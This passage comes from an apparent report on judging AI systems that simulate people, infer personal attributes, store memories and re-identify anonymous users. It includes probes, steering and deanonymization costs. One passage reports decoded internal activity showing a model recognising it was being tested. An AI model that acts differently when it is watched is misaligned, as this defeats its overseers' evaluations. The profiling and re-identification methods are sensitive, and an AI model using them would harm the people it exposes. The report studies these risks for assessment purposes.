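| Biased averages (in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong spread of answers (steps each answer must move) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
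| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension (share of variation) | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Attitudes following ideology (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects (multiple of real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Too much rational self-interest in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer data removed about half of most distortions and eliminated none. The remaining distortions can still mislead operators. Too little variety hides unusual people, such as the few patients who would give up a medicine over a small price rise. A political party that relied on the demographic twins would see voters whose opinions on every subject followed from their ideology, though real voters' opinions are much more mixed. Inflated effects lead planners to recruit too few participants for experiments. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square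 of the effect's size, so a planner who trusted an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

The exception was the economic games, which participants played for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from interviews and surveys missed their person's choice by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's choices in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.90, so random choices don't explain the twins' errors. The twins' predictions were too close to the choice that earns the most money, and adding the person's life story did not correct this. After fine-tuning, the model instead predicted the same overly generous choice for nearly everyone.

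Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how these affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the gap between what EY's respondents said and what heirs apparently do. It matters for commercial use because many of the questions companies put to simulators concern prices and other incentives.

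Another test is whether a twin resembles its own person more than it resembles anyone else. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that demographic twins fail this test, and Park and colleagues confirmed this with 200 participants. The demographic twins agreed with their own person 61% of the time and with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the simulation 64% of the time. They also matched the person more often than they matched the prediction from that person's demographics, but by less than four percentage points.

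Not all twins built from rich data do this well. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reported in September on a study in which twins did not reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) cites a large study in which twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 measures and correlated at only about 0.2 with the person each was modelled on. A buyer therefore can't assume that another company's twins will match the Stanford results.

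A model may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. The demographic twins were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Interviews and surveys reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency. However, the gap between religious attendance groups grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

### Results from Europe and Turkey

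Most of this evidence is American, but Imam's study of November 2026 covers about 40 European countries. It tests predictions about groups, not individuals. He fine-tuned a language model on more than 12 million published breakdowns of survey answers by characteristics such as age, education or region. Given the national result, the model predicts how far above or below it a group will be. If 40% of a country and 46% of its under-30s support a policy, any prediction above 40% for the under-30s gets the direction right.

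On 382 real group differences, Imam's model got the direction right 84% of the time. A simple statistical model, which adds each group's typical past departure to the national figure, was right 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two general-purpose models without this training, did about as well as Imam's model on direction and were more accurate on questions with new wording. His model also did worse than simply assuming that each group's last known gap had stayed the same, when tested on surveys from after the release of the language model he started from. Most questions in those surveys repeated earlier ones, so for regular surveys on familiar topics, last year's results may be the best prediction available. Imam founded the company that sells his model. He has not disclosed the model's training sources, so nobody else can fully reproduce the results.

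Özkan tested simulations of Turkey in July 2026, using the answers of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. He compared two ways of using one language model. In the first, the model directly estimated what percentage of the population would choose each option. In the second, he had the model play 40 characters based on real respondents, had each one choose an option, and pooled the choices. Across four scenarios, the most popular option averaged 36% with the first method and 69% with the second. The characters mostly gave the same sensible answer, although they were meant to add variety.

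Unlike that comparison, a past national election shows which method is closer to real Turks. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but the simulated individuals gave it 88%. Özkan notes that the survey didn't record people's loyalties or their opinions of candidates, which decide votes, so supporters of two very different parties looked alike in their values. The direct method came close to the official result, but he attributes this to the model recalling the result, which was well known before its training ended.

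Accuracy on surveys also transferred poorly to actions. When 60 simulated travellers booked a flight from Istanbul to Berlin, 80% took the cheapest option. Income made some difference, with 32% of high earners and 7% of middle earners paying for comfort, but the model's tendency to choose the cheapest fare outweighed it.

One country can't represent all countries outside the West, but Özkan cites a benchmark with data from more than 130 countries, on which the best model scored about 41 out of 100. An operator simulating people in Kenya or Indonesia will probably need local tests, even if the vendor's results for Americans are excellent.

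### Predicting how lives turn out

Predictions of life outcomes are harder to check than predictions of opinions, because the outcomes take years to arrive. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020). The organizers gave 160 teams detailed data on several thousand American children from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. No entry did much better than a simple formula with four variables. Explaining 20% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11%, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

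Lundberg and colleagues later replied with *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), for which they interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguished two kinds of error. No method could remove the first kind with the data available, such as errors due to later events or to facts the survey never recorded. Data on more families or better methods might reduce the second kind. If the second kind made up much of the failure, larger datasets should help.

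Savcisens and colleagues argue from life2vec, their model of Danish registers, that detailed data do improve predictions. Their score for predicting death within four years rose from 74% with basic job and income records to 79% with full employment and hospital records. This is a reason to doubt that the American result sets a general limit, but it doesn't overturn that result, because the two studies predicted different things and hospital records are more informative about death than childhood surveys are about school grades.

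The 79% (78.8% before rounding) is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted (its sensitivity) and the share of survivors that it correctly predicted (its specificity). It is often misread as the share of people about whom the model was right. Guessing that everyone survives gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it is right about every survivor and wrong about every death. Life tables based on age and sex scored 55.5%, and an older type of neural network scored 77.8%, only a point below life2vec.

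The share of people in the test sample who died also matters. The supplement by Savcisens and colleagues describes a "semi-random" sample of 100,000 people, and the score it gives for random guessing implies that roughly 8% of them died. Some journalists reported that half had died, perhaps because the researchers trained the model on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals.

How many flagged people actually die depends heavily on how common death is. Take a model with 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity, and 10,000 people of whom 300, or 3%, will die. The model flags 234 of those who die, but it also flags 22% of the 9,700 survivors, which is 2,134 people. Only 234 of the 2,368 flagged people die, or about one in ten. The same model looks very different in other populations:

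| Share of people who die | Share of flagged people who die |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78% |
| 8% | 24% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% |

life2vec's other scores suggest that it flagged about 70% of the people who died and cleared about 88% of those who survived, so about a third of the people it flagged in the test died. With the same detection rates in a population where 3% die, that share would fall to about 15%. The researchers' own results for leaving Denmark, a rarer outcome, also show how rarity lowers this share. Balanced accuracy for that prediction was 73%, but the accompanying scores imply that only about 7% of the people flagged as likely to leave did so.

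In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Salganik points out that predicting survival for everyone aged 35 to 65 is already quite accurate, which makes the model's real value hard to judge. In the 3% example, that prediction is right for about 97% of people and the model's predictions are right for about 78%. An insurer could still profit from the model, because the people it flags die at more than three times the average rate, even though about nine in ten of them survive. If the insurer refused cover to everyone flagged, it would turn away more than 2,000 people who survive to avoid covering 234 who die.

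Some deaths have few warning signs in the records. The researchers examined five deaths among people whom the model had placed at or near the lowest risk. Two were accidents, and the others were from brain cancer, cervical cancer and a heart attack. The model also missed more deaths the further in the future they were. Personality was even harder to predict, and life2vec did no better than chance on the statement about always making friends first in a new place.

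### Predicting what has not happened yet

Most of these tests use outcomes that already existed when the researchers ran the model. An operator usually wants to know what a new price, law or message would change, and matching survey answers is weak evidence that the model can predict this (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Experiments provide a better test because researchers give the treatment to a random half of the participants and measure its effect by comparing the two halves.

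Ashokkumar and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, so the twins were good at distinguishing larger effects from smaller ones, even though they overestimated them. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). In studies left out of the training, its predictions were 26% closer to the human responses than those of the same model without this training. When the training included some of a study's conditions, the improvement on the others was 71%, which suggests that a small trial with real people can considerably improve simulations of further variants.

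Field experiments are closer than laboratory experiments to what a government or company would do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the model's training data may have included accounts of these experiments, and Özkan cites a review in which only one of 53 studies controlled for this problem. The 78% should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing that an experiment confirmed the researchers' expectations, since published experiments probably do so more often than not.

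Models are particularly weak at predicting small effects. In one of the Stanford experiments, the treatment had no detectable effect on real participants. The demographic twins showed a clear positive effect and the survey twins a clear negative one, while the twins that had interviews correctly showed none. Özkan cites work in which 68% to 83% of effects absent in people were statistically significant in synthetic data. A company that tests twenty slogans on simulated customers may therefore find several that seem to work but have no effect on real customers.

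A model's answer to a "what if" question may also change for the wrong reason. When Özkan changed a relevant detail in his prompts, the average opinion moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. When he changed an irrelevant detail, it moved by 1.49 points. An assessor can easily repeat this check on any simulator by testing an irrelevant change alongside the policy of interest.

When a model's forecast of a public event is published beforehand, the model can't have relied on memory of the outcome. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July report that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on a test called ForecastBench. This is evidence that AI can forecast social events. But forecasting whether something will happen is a different task from simulating a population or working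 out what an action would change. For example, a forecaster can predict an election from polls, markets and news without modeling individual voters.

Aaru's election forecasts show that a few results are weak evidence of how well a model predicts. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported in September that the company had predicted a New York congressional primary in June to within 371 votes, but the result was already known when the article appeared. Chua's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024), which Semafor published before the presidential election, gave Aaru's forecast of a narrow victory for Kamala Harris, who lost. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reported that most of Aaru's predictions were wrong, and that its co-founder Cameron Fink replied that 53–47 was not significantly different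 from 48–52.

Fink had a point, because one close race can't refute a forecast that rated it as close, but one accurate forecast can't confirm a method either. Roytburg reports that Aaru's later forecast of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes, and that Aaru failed to predict the actions of Donald Trump and Jerome Powell despite decades of their public statements. Judging the method fairly would require dozens of forecasts with stated probabilities, including all the failures. About 70% of the events that a reliable forecaster rates at 70% should happen.

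Imam has set up a test of this kind for a planned metro closure. He predicts that 11.8% of the affected riders will change their behaviour, more of them under 40 than over, and he has recorded a digital fingerprint of the forecast so that he can't alter it unnoticed. The model produced that figure by adjusting a standard transport formula, which gives 9.3% by itself. Without the formula, the model predicted 45%, and its prediction barely changed with the length of the delay, so an accurate forecast would be due mostly to the formula.

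Even when the line closes, nobody will observe what the same riders would have done that month if it had stayed open, so researchers will have to estimate this from earlier months or from similar riders elsewhere.

Randomised trials solve this problem for averages. Suppose a pharmacy raises the price for a random half of its customers, and 30% of them stop taking their medicine, compared with 10% of the rest. The rise increased stopping by 20 percentage points, but the trial doesn't identify the customers who stopped because of it. They may be as few as 20% of all customers, if everyone who would stop at the old price would also stop at the new one, or as many as 30%, if none of them would. No trial can check a twin's prediction that a particular customer would stop because of the price, but a trial can check whether the effect is larger among the customers for whom the twin predicts this.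 If a government changes a benefit for the whole country on the same day, there is no comparison group, and any estimate of what would otherwise have happened has to come from other countries, earlier years or the model itself.

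## Finding out what a system knows or can infer about particular people

A system may reveal a customer's age, religion or illness even if it can't predict whether the customer will stop taking a medicine. This is true even of general assistants, which nobody designed to describe people.

An assessor should ask separately what the system has stored about a person, what it could infer on request, and what it uses. If an assistant's memory file contains the line "takes insulin", the system has stored that fact. Without that line, the assistant might still be able to infer that the user has diabetes from months of questions about food. If it then asks a hotel for a room with a fridge for the insulin, it is using what it stored or inferred. A yes to one question doesn't settle the others, so each needs its own test.

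### What an assistant writes down

Stored facts are the easiest to check, because users can often export their own data. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated to researchers. The histories of 766 users contained 7,051 memory entries. For 95% of these entries, the preceding message contained no request to remember anything. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found a similar share, 96%, among 2,050 entries from 80 users. Of those entries, 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

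Zaman and Hoque's classifier found health information in 41% of entries. Most of it was fairly mild, with about 62% of those entries recording facts such as age, gender or occupation that users had mentioned as background to a health question. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions, patient numbers and the names of clinics or doctors accounted for 515 entries, about 7% of the total. Summarising can also distort what a user said, so someone who asks about a cough one evening may be recorded as having a persistent cough.

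The donors exported their data in February 2026, before OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory to draw on many conversations in the background, so these percentages may no longer hold. An export may also leave out embeddings and scores the company has computed about the user. An assessor should ask the company for a list of everything it keeps about a user rather than rely on the file users can download.

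### Asking for personal attributes

To test what a system can infer, an assessor gives it ordinary text by people whose details the assessor already knows, and asks it for those details. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration. According to *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on what transcribed speech reveals, the study used 520 real Reddit profiles with eight attributes each, and showed that language models could infer personal information they had not memorised from their training text.

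*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from that work. In it, the writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions the price of size 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The text doesn't state the writer's city, gender or age, but hook turns suggest Melbourne, the size suggests a woman, and the series, which first aired in 1990, suggests someone aged 45 to 50.

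Staab and colleagues did not release their profiles because the contents are sensitive. Many later researchers instead use SynthPAI, a public set of comments that language models wrote in the character of 300 invented people. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on invented and real users. When they simply gave it a person's comments and asked for the attributes, it succeeded 89% of the time on SynthPAI and 92% of the time on real comments from 208 Reddit users, though for the Reddit users it had to infer only age and sex. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

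Khan and colleagues also built a system that identifies the comments behind each guess. It was somewhat less accurate on the real users, at 85%, but typically cited only about 3% of a person's comments, or roughly 13 for someone with 450, the sample average. Given only the cited comments, the model got 52% of attributes right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. People who want to be harder to profile may therefore not have to delete everything, although the comments they keep can contain the same clues.

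These success rates are hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) provide that comparison for 1,057 ChatGPT users in the same four countries. They removed every message in which their filter found a direct statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and checked its guesses against a survey.

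| Attribute | Most common answer for everyone | Conventional statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the model's guesses that are right) with recall (the share of a group's members that it finds). The language model was far better than the alternatives at inferring country, but hardly better than a conventional model at inferring age. When it settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of a person's messages, the smallest portion the researchers tested. An operator that deletes conversations after a year may therefore still be able to infer that a regular user is, say, a Brazilian man.

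The model's errors were systematic. It identified only half of the women as women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. It placed only 53% of Pakistani users in Pakistan, and often took the others for Americans or Britons. Its written explanations show that it made these errors because it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth. When it answered "Nigeria" or "Pakistan", it was right at least 98% of the time, but the sample included nobody from Ghana or Bangladesh, whom it might have mistaken for Nigerians or Pakistanis.

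So the same system exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misdescribes those who don't, and it can harm both groups. If an advertiser uses its guesses to decide who sees an advertisement for a software job, a woman may miss the advertisement because the system correctly classifies her as a woman, though she would see it if the system classified her as a man.

Newer models can make similar mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged the ages of writers whose style did not match their age. It used only three writing samples, too few to estimate an error rate. But it shows a weakness in tests on ordinary online text. Older people often do write more formally there, so a model can score well by relying on that pattern, even if it misjudges the people who don't fit it.

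A model can infer an attribute from text about something else. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models detect political leanings in forum posts on general subjects. Other results combine inference with simply reading what a person disclosed. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly identified at least one sensitive attribute in 239 of 240 conversations, and an average of about seven of 21 attributes per conversation. An attribute counted only if the conversation had disclosed it, so the result is better evidence of how much personal information such conversations contain than of how well a model can guess.

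An assistant's refusal to guess a user's religion is weak evidence that it can't. Its developer may have trained it to decline the question, and could ask a version without that training.

### Testing which facts an assistant uses

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants use what they can infer about a person, without needing access to the models' internals. They gave five current assistants a memory file about an invented person and asked them to handle a routine message, such as a hotel booking. In some runs, the file included three records that pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. A second language model then guessed the attribute from only the incoming message and the assistant's reply.

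The researchers chose tasks that an assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also ran each task without those records and subtracted the rate at which the reader still guessed the attribute, so what remained was due to the assistant's use of the records. In one example, the assistant asked for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentioned diabetes, but a travel coordinator could easily guess it from those requests.

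| Assistant, told to protect privacy | Named the attribute | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The test counted a leak if the reader could identify the attribute within three guesses from any one of five replies, so a single reply would leak less often. Even so, a check that only searched replies for the word "diabetes" would have given three of these assistants an almost perfect score. The privacy instruction did help, as the figure for GPT-6.1-Sol was 40.8% without it.

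An assessor can apply the same design to other decisions by creating two customer profiles that differ in one stored fact and comparing what the system offers each. If the prices or recommendations differ consistently, the system uses the fact. If they don't, the result holds only for that task, because a fact that doesn't affect a hotel booking may greatly affect an insurance quote.

### Reading a model's internal activity with a probe

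With access to the model itself, an assessor can look for information that never appears in its replies. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read one fact from those numbers. The usual kind is linear and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where x is the list of internal numbers and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The term θ·x means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. With x = (0.5, −1, 2) and θ = (2, 1, 1), the sum is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and p is about 0.88. The probe gives an 88% chance that the user is, for example, over 64.

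In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the lists of 5,120 numbers that Llama 2, an open chatbot from Meta, computes as it processes text. They had no suitable conversations with real people, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in the character of users with assigned attributes. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence about the user and trained the probes on Llama 2's internal activity at the last word. On conversations left out of the training, the best probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age.

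This doesn't yet show that the chatbot had worked out who it was talking to. The probe might have learned to do that itself. Researchers use several control tests to find out:

- They replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a coin toss for each word in the vocabulary. A probe that learns these too is flexible enough to learn answers that the model never computed.
- They train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the model's training contributed little.
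- They train a classifier on the text alone. If this matches the probe, the probe may only be picking up words that passed through the model.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied the text-only test to the conversations from Chen and colleagues. A classifier that only counted short runs of characters or words was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The writers of those conversations had been told to make the attribute show, so their wording revealed it.

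Garg proposes reporting a probe's result as (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the floor is the score from the text alone and the ceiling is the best possible score. In another study, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using number comparisons, then tested them on Spanish translations. The text-only classifier scored 49% and the probes 97%, so the probes closed (97 − 49) / (100 − 49), or 94%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. For the user attributes, the floor was almost as high as the ceiling. Garg concludes that the accuracy figures for those attributes can neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

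### Changing the internal picture

Even if a probe finds real information, the model may not use it. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the model's internal activity and observe its answers. They replace the activity x with x + N·v, where v is the direction that the probe associates with an attribute and N sets the size of the change. If the direction has nothing to do with how the model answers, adding it should not make the answers fit a different kind of user.

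Chen and colleagues changed the activity in ten layers of the chatbot and tested the effect with 30 questions for each attribute. For each question, such as how to style hair for a formal event, they produced two answers, for instance one with the activity pushed towards "female" and one towards "male". GPT-4 then had to tell which was which. It got 28 to 30 right, depending on the attribute, compared with an average of 15 for guessing. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were less effective for changing it than a second set, trained on the activity at the end of the user's own message. An auditor who uses only the most accurate probe may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on an attribute.

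Some effects would have been hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, and Garg's text-only test doesn't challenge it. But the researchers chose a strength that would produce clear effects, so the result doesn't show how much the attribute matters in ordinary use. An assessor could test that by removing the information from the internal activity and checking whether answers to real users change. Chen and colleagues also used their probes to build a display where users can see and correct the chatbot's four estimates. They tried it with 19 people, most of them from scientific or technical backgrounds, and report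 that it helped participants notice biased answers.

Later work shows that a model's internal activity can expose personal information even without proof that the model "knows" it. Some newer models keep a running block of numbers, called a recurrent state, instead of reprocessing all the earlier text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) sampled under 0.2% of this state from a Qwen model for each of the 300 SynthPAI authors. From those numbers alone, a classifier estimated age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age. It also predicted sex, relationship status and education better than always guessing the most common answer.

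The classifier may have relied on traces of particular words, so Garg's objection could apply to claims about what the model had worked out. The objection matters much less for privacy, because a company that deletes a conversation but keeps the state may still hold enough to estimate the user's age.

### Putting internal activity into words

A probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect. An assessor who tests only for age and gender will not discover that a chatbot also distinguishes users who seem lonely. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could help, because the assessor does not have to choose the categories in advance.

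Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool for its Claude models. The tool learns to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary English and then rebuild the activity from that English. A blog post about the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, the decoded text indicated that the model had recognised a test. The post also warns that decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the model layer it comes from, so an auditor needs to validate even a recurring theme independently before reporting it as a finding.

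A decoded sentence such as "the user is probably a teenager" is therefore only a lead. An assessor would next change the cues to age in the conversation, check whether the decoded sentence changes with them, and intervene on the model's internals to see whether its replies depend on what the sentence describes. Few outsiders can do any of this for a commercial model, because the developer controls access to its internals.

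### Linking a record to a named person

Inferred attributes become more dangerous when combined, because a few facts are often enough for re-identification, which means linking a record or profile without a name to the person it concerns. Latanya Sweeney showed that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, so in an area with 8,000 residents, most people share theirs with no one else.

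Until recently, linking free text to a person took a skilled investigator hours of work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. They took descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the descriptions to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for almost all the others, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

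A second experiment went in the other direction. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts (about 445) and made four or five errors. An older method, which compares lists of features such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%, or one account.

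Lermen and colleagues point out that these were easy cases. People who link their forum account to their professional profile are probably not trying to hide, and they may reveal more in their comments than people who are. The agent did worse on Reddit users who had posted in a forum about software careers, identifying 9 of 36. People who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers split the activity of 9,781 film fans into two separate profiles, their system matched 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. In both groups, 90% of its answers were right.

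One test involved people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not confirm the matches with certainty.

The experiments with 338 and 987 people had another feature that rarely holds in practice, which is that everyone the system looked for was there to be found. If an operator searches for the authors of anonymous posts in a customer database, most of them may not be customers at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case:

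precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)U).

Here π is the share of people who have a match, T is the share of those whom the system correctly identifies, and F is the share of those whom it links to the wrong person. U is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose T is 45%, and F and U are both 0.5%. For 10,000 searches, these invented rates give:

| People who have a match | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Precision |
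|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

The system is the same in every row. An operator who buys it because of the results in the first row and uses it under the conditions in the last would accuse about eleven wrong people for each right one. Raising the threshold reduces the errors but also the number of people found.

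Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the system would find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. Their data can't confirm this. In a million searches, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could name only one wrong person in all the other searches. The experiment included only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million.

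Re-identification can still be dangerous. A stalker or a police force may have narrowed the search to a few hundred people before using the system, which puts their case near the top of the table. A wrong identification can also seriously harm someone who didn't write the post.

### People who gave no data

A person can stay off every platform and still be predictable, in part because others write about them. *Profiling for Pennies* presents a system that takes a name and an employer or university and builds a profile from public sources in under ten minutes for less than three dollars. More than 90% of the facts it reported were accurate. Much of the material comes from universities, employers and community groups, which publish newsletters and lists of prizewinners. The people it describes often can't get it removed.

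Private conversations also contain information about other people. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 428,865 of the messages their donors sent to ChatGPT. About 17,000 of these, or nearly 4%, were mainly about family life and relationships. The donors consented to the research, but their partners, parents and children had no say in it. If an assistant stores the fact that a user's brother has lost his job, it holds information about someone who may never have used it.

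A system can also infer facts about a person that nobody has written down from data about their relatives. For example, a child has a 50% chance of inheriting Huntington's disease from an affected parent, so a man whose maternal grandfather had the disease has a 25% chance of carrying the gene variant. If he tests positive, his mother almost certainly carries it too, so his result reveals her status even if she had decided not to find out. Most links between relatives are much weaker, but relatives share homes, incomes and religions as well as genes, and a model trained on family records can use all of these.

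People tend to resemble their friends, so an operator can use what it knows about friends to make inferences about a person. Suppose a town is evenly divided between two parties and 70% of each person's friends share that person's choice. An operator who knows how one friend votes can guess the person's vote with 70% accuracy. If four out of five friends support the same party, the probability that the person supports it too is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. This calculation treats each friend as an independent clue, but real friends influence one another and often met in the same place, so an operator learns less from five of them than the formula implies.

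An operator can also infer things about a person from data on strangers who resemble them. Life2vec's builders needed personality surveys from fewer than 10,000 Danes to produce a model that could be run on the records of millions. Demographic facts alone did little to improve the Stanford twins' predictions of opinions, but detailed records of purchases or illnesses can reveal much more. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that rules should apply whenever a system makes claims about a particular person's mind and somebody acts on them, whatever the vendor calls the system and wherever the data came from.

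Suppose 900 of a pharmacy's 1,000 customers agree to long interviews about their medicines and 100 refuse. From the 900, the pharmacy can learn which refill patterns tend to come before someone stops taking a medicine. It can then look for those patterns in the other 100 customers' refill records, which it has to keep anyway. Those customers have kept their reasons private, but the pharmacy can still predict whether they will stop. Its predictions may be less accurate for them, since people who refuse interviews can differ from people who accept, and the pharmacy has no interviews to show how.

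## Judging how much power the model gives its operator

A pharmacy that can predict which customers will stop taking a medicine has power over them only if it can use the prediction to change what they do. It needs a way to reach them, and they must not be able to switch pharmacies easily. The same model therefore gives more power to a country's only pharmacy chain than to one of fifty competitors, even if its predictions are equally accurate for both.

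### How predictions become power

An operator can try a thousand messages, prices or policies on simulated people and use only the best one on real people. The benefit depends on how much the options really differ and how well the simulation ranks them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured the differences using 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviation of the effects, a measure of how widely they vary, was about half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, an operator who picks the best performer in a simulation can expect to beat the average advertisement by

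gain = r × s × m.

Here r is the correlation between simulated and real effects, and s is the standard deviation as a share of the average effect. The last term, m, is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws typically exceeds the average. With s at one half, the gains are:

| Correlation between simulated and real effects | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
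|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 75% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 113% | 146% |

For an operator with ten messages and a correlation of 0.3, doubling the correlation helps about as much as testing a thousand messages instead of ten. The Stanford twins reached a correlation of 0.92 across five quite different experiments, but versions of one advertisement are probably much harder to rank. Hewitt and colleagues found that features such as tone, emotion and speaker explained at most about a third of the variation in effects. Features that helped in 2018 often did not help in 2020, so a simulator trained on past campaigns may rely on patterns that no longer hold.

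The gains from testing also depend on how many people the operator can reach. In calculations for a typical Senate race, testing on real respondents wins about 15,200 extra votes for a campaign with $5 million to spend and 1,600 for one with $1 million. A cheap simulator would reduce the cost of testing, but the richer campaign could still show the advertisement that tested best to more people.

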